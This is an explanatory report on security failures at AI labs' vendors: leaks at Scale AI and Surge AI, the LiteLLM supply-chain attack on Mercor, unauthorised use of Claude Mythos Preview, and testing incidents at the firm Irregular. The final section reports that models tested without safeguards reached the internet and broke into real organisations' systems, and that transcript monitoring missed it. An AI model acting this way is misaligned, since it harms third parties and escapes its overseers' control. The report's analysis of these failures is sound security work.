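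OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving Scale AI but gave a different reason. A spokesperson told Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, that OpenAI had started winding down the work before Meta's investment, because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. Days earlier, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had indicated that the company would keep working with Scale. A slow wind-down could explain both statements, but the change of tone makes it hard to rule out that the deal played a part.

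The evidence that customers left because of Meta comes mostly from unnamed sources and from Scale's competitors, who had an interest in saying so. The head of Turing, another vendor, called neutrality "essential", and the head of Handshake said demand had "tripled overnight". Brendan Foody of Mercor, who sold technology for recruiting labellers, told Reuters that many labs now wanted to hire them in-house to keep their data secure.

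### What a shared vendor can learn

A vendor can learn a lot about a lab's plans without reading its rubrics. If a lab suddenly asks for 200 tax accountants and wants the work finished by March, the vendor could guess that the lab is preparing a product for accountants, and estimate when it will launch and how much the lab is spending on it. The people who recruit and pay the accountants need the details of the request to do their jobs.

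The project files reveal more because they include the lab's rubrics and the questions meant to stump its models. According to Reuters, customers often give Scale confidential data and prototype products. Five sources told Reuters that competing labs feared Meta could learn their research priorities and plans.

A vendor with several competing customers can also compare them. If one lab buys thousands of examples of a task and another has stopped buying them, the second lab may have solved the problem or given up on it. No single lab has this information about its competitors. A vendor could misuse this information even if no lab owned any of its shares, for example by recommending one customer's method to another.

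Leaving Scale solved only part of the problem. A person familiar with the matter told Metz that OpenAI was relying more on newer vendors such as Mercor. Meta didn't own half of Mercor, but Mercor also came to work for OpenAI's competitors and suffered its own breach in 2026.

### Can a contract keep customers apart?

Scale promised that Meta would have no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. Wang would have no role in daily operations and, like other directors, would withdraw from matters where he had a conflict of interest, according to Lennon and Levinson. Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) quotes the new interim chief executive, Jason Droege, as saying that Meta had "no preferential access". Droege wrote in a letter published by Scale that its commitment to protecting customer data had not changed.

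There is no public evidence that Scale broke these promises, or that an independent auditor checked them. Meta had a financial reason to respect the promises, because its stake would lose about $3.6 billion if the loss of customers cut Scale's value by a quarter. But Meta may have cared more about hiring Wang and securing its own supply of data than about the value of its shares.

A vendor can give each customer separate storage and teams, delete files when a project ends, and stop labellers on one project from opening another project's files. A contract can require these steps and let the customer claim damages if the vendor fails to take them.

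Managers' work is harder to separate by customer. Whoever decides whether the best physicists go to Google's project or xAI's needs to know what both customers want. A board also has to discuss the company's revenue, so a director might learn, without seeing any of a competitor's data, that the competitor had doubled its spending with the vendor. Withdrawing from a discussion works only if someone recognises the conflict before the discussion starts.

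Wang had run Scale since founding it in 2016 and presumably knew a lot about its customers before he joined Meta. A duty of confidentiality forbids him to share what he knows, but it would be difficult to tell whether something he remembered had influenced one of his decisions. If Meta later released a product like Google's, Google would struggle to prove that the idea came from Scale rather than from a former Google employee or Meta's own researchers.

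Scale's open links also undermined its promises to keep customers' information separate. While the links worked, a Meta employee with a link to Google's manuals could have opened them without help from Wang or Scale's board.

### Open files at Surge AI

Surge AI had the same problem with open files. In July 2025, Business Insider found documents about Surge's work on Anthropic's Claude that anyone with the link could open on Google Drive. The documents showed that contractors were helping to make Claude sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*.

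One spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites that contractors could use, including Harvard and the Mayo Clinic, and more than 50 that they had to avoid, including Reddit and The New York Times. Tom's Guide suggested that licensing or copyright was the most likely reason for the bans, though nobody has confirmed this. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the financial research firm Morningstar, all on the permitted list, told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their material.

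Anthropic said that Surge had made the list of websites on its own and that Anthropic hadn't known it existed. If so, the usual advice to restrict access to a lab's documents would not have protected the list. Vendors turn a lab's requests into their own manuals, examples and lists, which can reveal much the same information as the lab's documents. These materials can also create legal trouble for the lab, because a court might not care which company chose the websites.

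Surge closed access to the files soon after Business Insider contacted it. The company said it restricted documents by project and access level "where possible". Business Insider did not report that anyone had misused the files.

Another publicly accessible Surge file might have been more useful to people trying to get round a chatbot's safeguards. *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes a long Google Docs manual on sensitive subjects such as medical advice, violence and hate speech. The manual was last updated in July 2024, a year before the report. Someone who knew which answers labellers considered acceptable could write requests that stayed just within those limits, though a model trained on the manual wouldn't necessarily follow it exactly.

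### Conversations that contractors could see

Four Meta contractors saw users' names, phone numbers and selfies because their job was to read chatbot conversations, not because of a leaked link. Some users had confided in the chatbot as if it were a friend or romantic partner, and some had sent explicit photos. The contractors, who worked through Alignerr and Scale-owned Outlier, told Business Insider that they saw unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on similar work for other technology companies (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

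Meta has confirmed that some contractors have such access, which makes this one of the better-documented cases. It said it had strict rules for handling such information and would act against anyone who shared or misused it. None of the four described a colleague sharing or misusing it. The disagreement is about how much the contractors needed to see. A project that teaches a chatbot to remember someone's hobbies might need real conversations, but the need for the person's phone number is less obvious.

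Such complaints are older than today's chatbots. In 2019, The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive recordings from its voice assistant Siri, and Bloomberg reported that Facebook was paying contractors to transcribe users' audio chats. Facebook said that the users had opted in and that it had paused the work.

### Workers accused of copying files

Google was investigating a contractor who had copied internal files over several weeks, according to The Information. A single unnamed source said the contractor had taken almost 2,000 screenshots and sent them to an unidentified outsider. The material included code, details of some developer accounts, and information on how Google checks Play app store accounts for fraud and malware. It reportedly did not include AI models or training data.

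Google has not publicly confirmed this account, so it is weaker evidence than the Surge and Scale leaks. If it is accurate, the contractor had much deeper access to the company than most labellers. Screenshots get around blocks on downloads, but taking 2,000 over 20 eight-hour working days would mean 100 a day, or about one every five minutes. Software that counted screenshots might have flagged this quickly, but a contractor who took five a day would have been harder to tell from a normal worker.

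In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale manager, Eugene Ling, in federal court in San Francisco. Scale alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor, and that he met Mercor's chief executive before leaving Scale. Claims Journal (2025) reports that some of the documents covered strategies for customers. Scale also alleges that Ling shared the files with Mercor, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025).

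Scale claims in its complaint that Mercor hired Ling to win more business from a company it calls "Customer A", according to The National (2025). Surya Midha, one of Mercor's founders, said the company was investigating and had hired many people from Scale. The two companies are competitors, and no court appears to have ruled on Scale's allegations.

The alleged theft would matter to labs even if the files contained no training data, because a vendor's strategy for a customer could describe what the customer plans to buy, how much it will pay and which problems it most wants to solve. Ling was a manager, so checking only labellers would have missed him. If he did put the files in his own Google account, closing his Scale account would not have removed them.

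### OpenAI's analytics supplier

Some OpenAI customer data also leaked through Mixpanel, which was not a labelling vendor. Mixpanel recorded how people used the website for OpenAI's API, which programmers use to connect their own software to OpenAI's models. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had entered part of its systems and copied customer data. It gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November.

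The data could include names, email addresses and approximate locations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach*. OpenAI said that the attacker had not reached its own systems and that no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details had leaked. It first said that the breach had not affected ChatGPT users, but now acknowledges in its notice that a limited number were affected because they had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API website.

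Mixpanel blamed "smishing", or phishing by text message, according to All Things How's *OpenAI severs Mixpanel over breach that exposed API user data*. The stolen names and addresses would make further phishing easier, because a fake warning about an API account is more convincing when it reaches the right address and uses the right name. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, but this couldn't recover the copied data. The theft is confirmed, but there is no public evidence that anyone used the data to break into an OpenAI customer's account.

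### Documents from earlier jobs

Confidential material can also move from other companies to the labs. OpenAI and Handshake AI reportedly asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs after removing anything confidential. A contractor might delete a client's name from a merger plan but leave in the sale price, the date and a description of the client's only factory. Anyone who knew the industry could probably still identify the company.

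The contractor may not have the right to share even a carefully edited document, because the employer often owns it. The lab would struggle to check this, since it usually can't ask the employer without revealing that it has the document. A press report described the request, and there is no confirmed case of a lab receiving another company's secrets this way.

The table compares the cases. "None reported" means that no evidence of misuse is public; some of these exposures would leave little trace.

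| Case | Asset exposed | Cause | Evidence of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI documents | Instructions and training material for Google, Meta and xAI; contractors' personal data | Open links, some of which allowed editing | None reported |
| Scale's work for Google | Quality of training data | Weak screening, according to former workers | Internal documents describe spam; Scale denies that it reached customers |
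| Meta's stake in Scale | Competitors' plans and training data, potentially | Part-ownership by a competing lab | None reported |
| Surge AI documents | List of websites and other material on Claude; a safety manual | Open links | None reported |
| Meta conversations | Users' names, contact details and photos | Access allowed as part of the job | None reported |
| Google contractor | Code and information about the Play store | Screenshots by an insider | One unnamed source says that an outsider received them |
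| Scale's suit against Mercor | Customer strategies and other business documents | Alleged copying to a personal Google Drive | Alleged by Scale; no known ruling |
| Mixpanel | Names, email addresses and approximate locations of OpenAI users | Phishing by text message, according to Mixpanel | Theft confirmed; no further misuse reported |
| Work from earlier jobs | Other employers' documents, potentially | Contractors decide what to remove | None reported |

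## Spring 2026: the Mercor breach and the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, attackers used tampered software to break into Mercor, a data-labelling vendor for OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, and downloaded personal information about its contractors. The following month, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The group reportedly used data stolen from Mercor to help work out where to find the model.

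### How malicious code got into LiteLLM

The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. A company using models from both OpenAI and Anthropic would normally write separate code for each. With LiteLLM, it can write the code once, and the library converts each request to the format the chosen service expects. Machines that run this kind of software often hold keys to many other services as well, which makes them useful targets for stealing credentials.

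Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, wrongly describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool". The code scanner was Trivy, a separate program that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software for security problems. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies Trivy as the suspected source of the attack.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), blames three weaknesses. The developers ran tests, security scans and releases in one shared environment. They permanently stored the credentials for publishing new versions there, where any program could read them. They also hadn't "pinned" Trivy to one particular version, so their system used the newest. When a compromised version came out, the system ran it, and the attackers got the publishing credentials.

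A scanner needs to read the code it checks, but it doesn't need the passwords used to publish the finished product. Least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires, would probably have stopped the attack at this point.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python software. They uploaded a second soon afterwards. Both versions searched a machine for passwords, cloud keys and similar credentials, encrypted what they found, and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. The second version also included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so it could steal credentials even if nobody on that machine used LiteLLM. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack.

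PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, but that was long enough to do a lot of damage because many companies' computers install software automatically. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) cites the security firm Snyk as saying that LiteLLM is typically downloaded millions of times a day. At 3 million downloads a day, spread evenly, there would be about 83,000 in 40 minutes. The number of infected companies would be much lower, because one company can download the same library hundreds of times and many companies request an older version. Mercor told Nolan it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

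Companies were safe if they had pinned an older version of LiteLLM or used its official ready-made package, which fixes the version of every component. LiteLLM now plans to wait before adopting new versions of other people's software. Waiting a day would have protected Mercor, since PyPI blocked the bad versions within the hour, but a company that always waits a day also gets security fixes a day late.

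### What happened at Mercor

The malicious code gave an intruder access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March, and the intruder downloaded data from them. Mercor confirmed the access and the download in its notice, but has not said which credentials the intruder used or when the company replaced them.

The intruder had access for up to six days, though Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked the activity". By 27 March, LiteLLM was telling anyone who had installed the malicious versions to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it immediately. Deleting the malicious software would not have been enough, because the intruder could keep using the stolen keys from anywhere. Mercor may have replaced some keys and missed others, which is easy to do when a company has hundreds.

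More than one criminal group may have taken part. Researchers attribute the tampering with LiteLLM to TeamPCP, which specialises in supply-chain attacks. A different group, Lapsus$, claimed to have Mercor's data. Lapsus$ usually tricks people into giving up their passwords, then demands money. According to Nolan, researchers at the security firm Wiz said that TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$. TeamPCP could have collected the keys and passed them on, but nobody has shown publicly that this is how Lapsus$ got the data. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claims Lapsus$ made.

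The reported size of the theft varies. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reported that Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan gave the claim as up to four terabytes. An unsigned legal summary by ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) breaks the larger figure down into a 211-gigabyte user database, 939 gigabytes of source code, and roughly three terabytes of stored files, which add up to about 4.2 terabytes. The smaller figure might cover only part of the stolen data, or Lapsus$ might have changed its claim. Lapsus$ had a reason to exaggerate because it was trying to sell the data.

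The larger figure is at least physically possible. Copying four terabytes in six days would take an average speed of

4 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 518,400 seconds = 7.7 million bytes per second

or about 62 megabits per second, which many home internet connections can manage. This doesn't mean that it happened, and Mercor has not published its own figure.

The table separates Mercor's findings from what other people have claimed about the stolen data.

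| Data | Mercor's public position | Claims by others |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' personal information | Intruder downloaded it for a "very limited subset" of experts | Lapsus$ claims a 211-gigabyte user database |
| Interview videos and identity documents | Not separately confirmed | Lapsus$ claims about three terabytes of stored files, including passports; it posted two sample videos |
| Screenshots and facial biometrics | Not separately confirmed | Plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed them |
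| Mercor's source code | Not confirmed | Lapsus$ claims 939 gigabytes |
| Slack messages and support tickets | Not confirmed | Lapsus$ posted samples that appear to contain them |
| Customers' data | "Very limited" impact | Unconfirmed reports mention datasets and secret projects |
| Employees' data | None affected | Internal Slack messages, if genuine, would probably include employees' names |

Mercor's statement about employees might mean that nobody took personnel files, in which case someone could still have stolen some internal messages. The statement also doesn't cover the labellers, because Mercor doesn't count its contractors as employees.

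### How many people lost data

Nobody has published a confirmed number of people affected. In its public update, Mercor (2026) said that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. One lawsuit puts the number at more than 40,000, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* (2026). That figure is probably an estimate, because the plaintiff filed the suit on 1 April, long before Mercor finished its investigation.

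The two statements could both be true, since 40,000 is only 0.8 per cent of five million. But only about 30,000 people work for Mercor in a typical week, so a "very limited subset" could be larger than the active workforce.

Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April, but did not start telling individuals which of their data had been stolen until 25 June, 87 days after the intruder's access ended. Mercor said it needed the time to review the data accurately. The copy of the notice on the Massachusetts government's website has a blank where each recipient's types of stolen data would be listed, so it doesn't show whether passports or interviews were stolen.

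Mercor offered the people affected two years of free credit monitoring and found no evidence that anyone had used their data for fraud. Credit monitoring can warn someone that a thief has applied for a loan in their name. It is much less useful if the thief has a scan of their passport and a recording of their face and voice, which are harder to replace than a password.

Such a theft could also create a new risk for labs, because vendors use identity documents and video interviews to decide whom to trust with a lab's projects. An impostor with both could try to pass as a qualified contractor, perhaps at a vendor that had never met the real person. There are no reports that this has happened with Mercor's data.

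### Did the attackers get the labs' secrets?

Mercor gives a plausible reason why its customers lost little. Many of them have contractors work on the customer's own platform, so their rubrics and training data would not normally be in Mercor's storage. But this may not apply to every customer, and Mercor called the losses "very limited", so some data may still have been taken. Mercor shared separate findings with each customer, so the labs may know much more than the public does.

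A vendor can also hold copies of material that belongs on a customer's platform. Contractors discuss projects in Mercor's Slack channels, and Mercor's monitoring program, Insightful, takes screenshots of their work. A screenshot of a rubric gives Mercor a readable copy even if the original stays on the lab's system.

Mercor's revenue and average pay suggest that its contractors work about 142,000 hours a week. If Insightful took a screenshot every ten minutes, an interval chosen only for illustration, it would make about 850,000 such copies a week. The number the intruder could have reached depends on where Mercor stored the images and how soon it deleted them, neither of which is public.

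Nolan mentions unconfirmed online reports that the breach compromised some customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. The samples posted by Lapsus$ reportedly included Slack data, but no one has publicly confirmed that they contained a lab's training instructions. It is reasonable to think that some confidential project information leaked, but much harder to say whether any of it would help a competitor.

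### How Mercor's customers reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. A spokesperson confirmed the pause to The Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The pause then seems to have become permanent, as Meta said it had ended its work with Mercor after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

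*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Mercor had lost its work with Meta because of the breach, and there is no public sign that Meta has returned. This is difficult to reconcile with Mercor's claim in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us over the last few months". Mercor might not count Meta as a frontier lab, or might mean only the labs that were still its customers.

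OpenAI kept its Mercor projects running while it checked whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. It does not appear to have published the result. ComplianceHub.Wiki reported in April that Anthropic had made no public comment on the breach.

Both responses make sense. A pause keeps new material away from a vendor that might still have an intruder in its systems, but it does nothing about files already taken. It also delays the customer's work, especially if the customer depends heavily on the vendor. The intruder's known access had ended by the time Mercor confirmed the breach, so continuing may have been less risky than it seemed, though OpenAI couldn't have been sure of that until the investigation was complete.

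### The lawsuits

Contractors began suing on 1 April, a day or so after Mercor confirmed the breach. HR Dive counted at least four class actions in the federal court for Northern California that month, and PYMNTS reported that there were at least seven nationwide by 23 April. No court appears to have decided whether any of the allegations are true.

Lisa Gill, whose complaint contains the estimate of 40,000 people, alleges that Mercor failed to use basic protections, including multi-factor authentication, encryption, regular password changes, limits on who could see personal data, and monitoring for unusual activity. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, may not stop someone who has stolen a key, because programs often log in with a key alone. Encryption doesn't help if the same key unlocks the data. But limits on access would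 have reduced what each stolen key could open, and good monitoring should detect terabytes of data leaving the company's systems.

After the breach, Mercor began replacing its credentials regularly, checking all the outside software it uses, tightening its network controls and paying for round-the-clock monitoring. Some of these measures match what Gill says was missing, but that doesn't prove her case, because Mercor may have been improving protections it already had.

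Another plaintiff, NaTivia Esson, says she worked for Mercor for a year and submitted a tax form with her personal details each time she received new work. If the company kept every form, it would have held many copies of the same sensitive information. A vendor that needs the details only once could delete the duplicates, which would leave an intruder fewer places to find the information.

In a Texas lawsuit, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran are suing Mercor along with LiteLLM's developer and Delve, a company that helps others obtain security certificates. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports, with auditors' conclusions written before customers had provided any evidence, and that LiteLLM got its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve. Mercor was not a Delve customer, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

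If the allegation is true, anyone who relied on LiteLLM's certificates was misled about its security. Even an honest audit might not have prevented the attack, because the auditor could easily have approved LiteLLM's password rules without noticing that its scanner could read the publishing credentials.

White and Beltran also allege that random screenshots taken by the monitoring software Insightful recorded other people's source code, bank details, medical information and confidential legal messages. They say Mercor then sold or gave this material, along with recorded interviews, to unnamed AI companies for training. Contractors had signed agreements not to disclose their other employers' secrets, but the software could have captured any that appeared on screen. An employment lawsuit had already included a complaint about monitoring software in October 2025, five months before the breach.

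In several of the complaints, the plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed the interview recordings along with facial biometrics, which are measurements of a face that a computer can use to recognise someone. Five applicants and workers are also suing Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM under an Illinois law on AI-analysed job interviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*. The law requires an employer to explain how the AI works, get the applicant's consent, and follow rules on deleting recordings.

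Mercor told The Wall Street Journal that it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" and complied with all relevant laws. It has confirmed that an intruder took personal information, but the separate claim that Mercor sold screenshots to AI companies comes only from the plaintiffs.

### Outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, eight days after the intruder's access to Mercor ended. The model had reportedly found and exploited weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, including some decades old. Criminals could use this ability as easily as security teams could, so Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations. This gave defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had comparable tools.

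About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online chat had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One member worked for a company contracted by Anthropic and already had some access to Anthropic's models through that job. The group reportedly guessed the new model's online location from the way Anthropic had labelled earlier models, helped by details from the Mercor breach.

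The group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. Its members claimed that they were curious about new models, meant no harm, and had avoided using Mythos for hacking. The demonstration is good evidence that they could use the model, but much weaker evidence of how they got in, how many people took part, or what they had asked the model outside the demonstration.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor environment and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected. It did not fully confirm the group's account. Anthropic does not appear to have published any later findings, so the role of the Mercor data remains unverified. The contractor's employer has not been publicly identified either, and may not be Mercor.

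If the account is accurate, finding the model should not have been enough to use it. The contractor's login presumably gave access to some models for legitimate work, and the system may have accepted it for Mythos as well. Checking each account's permission for each model would prevent this, even if everybody knew the model's address. Names that follow a pattern are also easy to guess, especially after earlier names leak.

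It is also unclear why nobody stopped the group sooner. A lab that runs a model on its own machines or a supplier's can record every request and the account it came from. But the lab would expect a contractor who tests models to send unusual requests at odd hours. If the group did stick to harmless requests, its use may have looked like ordinary testing.

If the same records were kept, Anthropic should be able to use them to find out what the group did. A thief running stolen weights would leave no such records. Cancelling the login would end the group's access, but its members would still know anything the model had already told them, such as how to exploit a particular weakness. There is no public evidence that the group asked for such information.

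### Security failures without stolen weights

Neither case involved a reported theft of model weights, which most security rules for frontier labs protect. A strict limit on how much data could leave Anthropic's servers would have kept the weights safe but still let the group send questions and read answers. Even perfect security for a lab's weights would not have protected the passports and project messages that Lapsus$ claims to have taken from Mercor.

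Reporting rules have a similar gap. The part of California's SB 53 that deals with stolen weights wouldn't cover the Mythos case, because the group used the model without stealing its weights. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches might apply, depending on how serious Anthropic judged this one to be.

The Mercor breach also started far from any lab. A lab that asked Mercor for a list of its software might have seen LiteLLM on it, but probably not Trivy, which could harm Mercor even if Mercor didn't use it. Suppose that a vendor relies, directly or indirectly, on 200 outside programs, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being tampered with in a given year. The chance that at least one is tampered with would be about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a vendor can't rely only on choosing reputable software and also has to limit what each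 program can reach.

The security of a restricted release also depends on suppliers. If 50 organisations each let 100 people use a restricted model, 5,000 people could share it. Even if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so within a year, somebody almost certainly would. A lab that restricts a model can expect to slow its spread and know who most of the users are, but it probably can't keep every outsider away for long.

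The reported link between the two cases makes a breach harder to assess. After an incident like Mercor's, a lab would first check whether rubrics, source code or customer data had been stolen, and a pattern in its model names would seem trivial by comparison. If Bloomberg's source is right, that pattern became useful only when somebody combined it with a login from another supplier and an announcement that a valuable new model existed. Anthropic may not have known on 7 April exactly what had leaked, because Mercor's investigation continued until June. It would have been safer to assume that the intruders knew everything Mercor knew, and to change anything that relied on secrecy.

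### Mercor's valuation doubles

On 10 November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. The investors included Benchmark, Felicis and Nvidia, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Mercor was discussing that valuation by July, little more than three months after the breach. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that Mercor's customers had more than doubled in a year to over 100.

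Mercor lost Meta as a customer and might have been worth still more without the breach, but its revenue kept growing quickly and its founders' estimated wealth nearly doubled, to $4.2 billion each. That would be surprising if customers and investors punished poor security heavily.

One reason labs may stay with Mercor is that they decide whether to keep buying from it, while contractors bear most of the risk from the stolen passports and tax forms. Contractors can stop working for Mercor, but that won't recover their documents, and there are plenty of other applicants. Labs would have more reason to leave if their own secrets had leaked, but Mercor has said, at least publicly, that very few did.

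The lawsuits may not change this much. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a survey of settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which companies typically paid $1 to $5 per person. At $5 each, 40,000 people would receive $200,000, which is about 35 minutes of sales at the $250 million a month Mercor claims. Biometric data and identity documents could make a settlement far more expensive, but even $1,000 each would come to $40 million, or about five days of sales, although most of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors.

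Labs may also doubt that another vendor would be safer. The attack on LiteLLM affected thousands of companies, so it is weaker evidence of carelessness at Mercor than a break-in at Mercor alone would be. Scale AI and Surge AI had also had leaks. Moving a project to a new vendor takes time, and for a while both vendors would hold the lab's material.

The labs seem to have reacted more strongly to Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale, when Google reportedly planned to leave, than to the Mercor breach. This may be because a vendor can repair its systems after a breach and promise to do better, while a competitor's stake gives customers a lasting reason to leave. Labs may also be privately demanding audits or tighter contracts, which could partly explain Mercor's new security measures.

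The new money will help Mercor sell to more kinds of customers. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) lists large technology companies, developers of open models and Fortune 500 companies. Foody presents this mix as an advantage because "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". That might reassure investors more than it reassures a lab worried about sharing a vendor with its competitors.

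Mercor also reportedly plans to seek customers in China. American labs would then share a vendor with companies that they and their government regard as strategic rivals. Mercor would have the same difficulty as Scale in keeping competing customers' information apart. Even if nobody broke a promise, an intruder in Mercor's systems might find material from both countries' labs.

Several American labs are among Mercor's largest customers, so they should have enough influence to object. If they threatened to leave together, Mercor would probably have to choose between them and the Chinese market. One lab acting alone would have less influence and would risk losing access to experts its competitors could still hire.

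## Outside testers and auditors, summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests set up by an outside firm, Irregular. OpenAI, Meta and Google have since confirmed similar incidents in Irregular's tests. That autumn, partly in response to such failures, labs promised outside evaluators more access.

### Why testers get models without safeguards

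Irregular, previously called Pattern Labs, is based in Tel Aviv and has about 45 employees. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes a typical test. Irregular tells a model to carry out a cyberattack inside a sandbox, an isolated set of machines that often has no internet connection, and scores how well it does. Some tasks are impossible, and for those Irregular scores the techniques the model tries. Afterwards, it recommends safeguards to the lab.

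The public versions of these models come with classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block harmful ones, such as requests to write malware. If a model failed a test with the classifiers on, the lab wouldn't know whether the model was incapable of the attack or the classifiers had stopped it. Criminals may later find a way around the classifiers, so labs turn them off to measure what the model can do without them. Labs also need the results before release, while there is still time to add safeguards.

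A testing firm therefore often works with a model that nobody fully understands yet and that has fewer restraints than it will ever have in public. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. That schedule leaves little time to read the logs or check that a sandbox is sealed.

### Who left the connection open

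In each incident, a model instructed to attack a simulated company found a working internet connection and broke into a real organisation's systems.

Anthropic has published the most about its part. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Irregular's environment had internet access, although Anthropic's prompt told the model it had none. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and doesn't say which got the settings wrong. It began checking old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate attack by its models on the AI platform Hugging Face. By 24 July Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, and it told Irregular on 27 July.

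In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Its first search had relied on an AI agent that missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic says the same partner built all four tests, so connections of this kind had gone unnoticed for about six months.

OpenAI learned of its incident from Irregular on 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted the firm. OpenAI (2026) attributes the incident to a misconfiguration in the testing environment and does not claim to have noticed anything itself. Meta's spokesperson blamed Irregular more directly, calling the cause "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN (quoted in Willison 2026).

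Google's incidents happened in May, but Google confirmed them only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* says that Google had not thought them worth announcing because its model stopped each time it identified a company as real. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said Google had worked with its partner on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes". This suggests that Google thought Irregular was at fault.

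| Lab | Who built the test environment | Explanation for the internet access | Who noticed, and when | When the lab confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | Misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic, 23–24 July; a fourth incident in August | 30 July; the fourth in September |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Misconfiguration in the testing environment | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
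| Meta | Irregular | Misconfiguration by Irregular | Not public; Irregular says it told the labs in late July | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular | Irregular says access was unintentionally available | Not public; Irregular says it told the labs in late July | 18 September |

Irregular probably bears most of the blame for the open connection, since it built and ran the environment. But the labs handed over models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic admits it could have checked the connection beforehand, and it also had transcripts of everything its models did. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents were mainly a supplier-management problem, not four labs separately losing control of their models.

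The transcripts were no help until somebody looked at the right ones. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six had reached a real organisation. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1 per cent of them, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6 per cent

Reviewing 10 per cent would have raised this to 47 per cent. Anthropic now says it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

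### Irregular's account

Irregular says the problem came from a single test scenario, in which a model had to help a dishonest employee steal data from a medium-sized company. An engineering team made up the company's name without noticing that it matched a real web address. The model received the internal addresses of the simulated target, but in a few runs it targeted the real site.

This explains only some of what the labs reported. Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios, and a matching name caused only one of them. In another, a model uploaded malicious software to a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Closing the internet connection would have prevented that, unlike better checks on company names. Irregular acknowledges that most of the issues it found resulted from internet access.

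The firm also explains why it missed the activity. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software checks for signs of an attack, but the test is meant to produce attacks, so nearly everything in the logs is one. A useful monitor needs a list of legitimate targets, which the lab and the vendor need to agree on in writing before the test begins.

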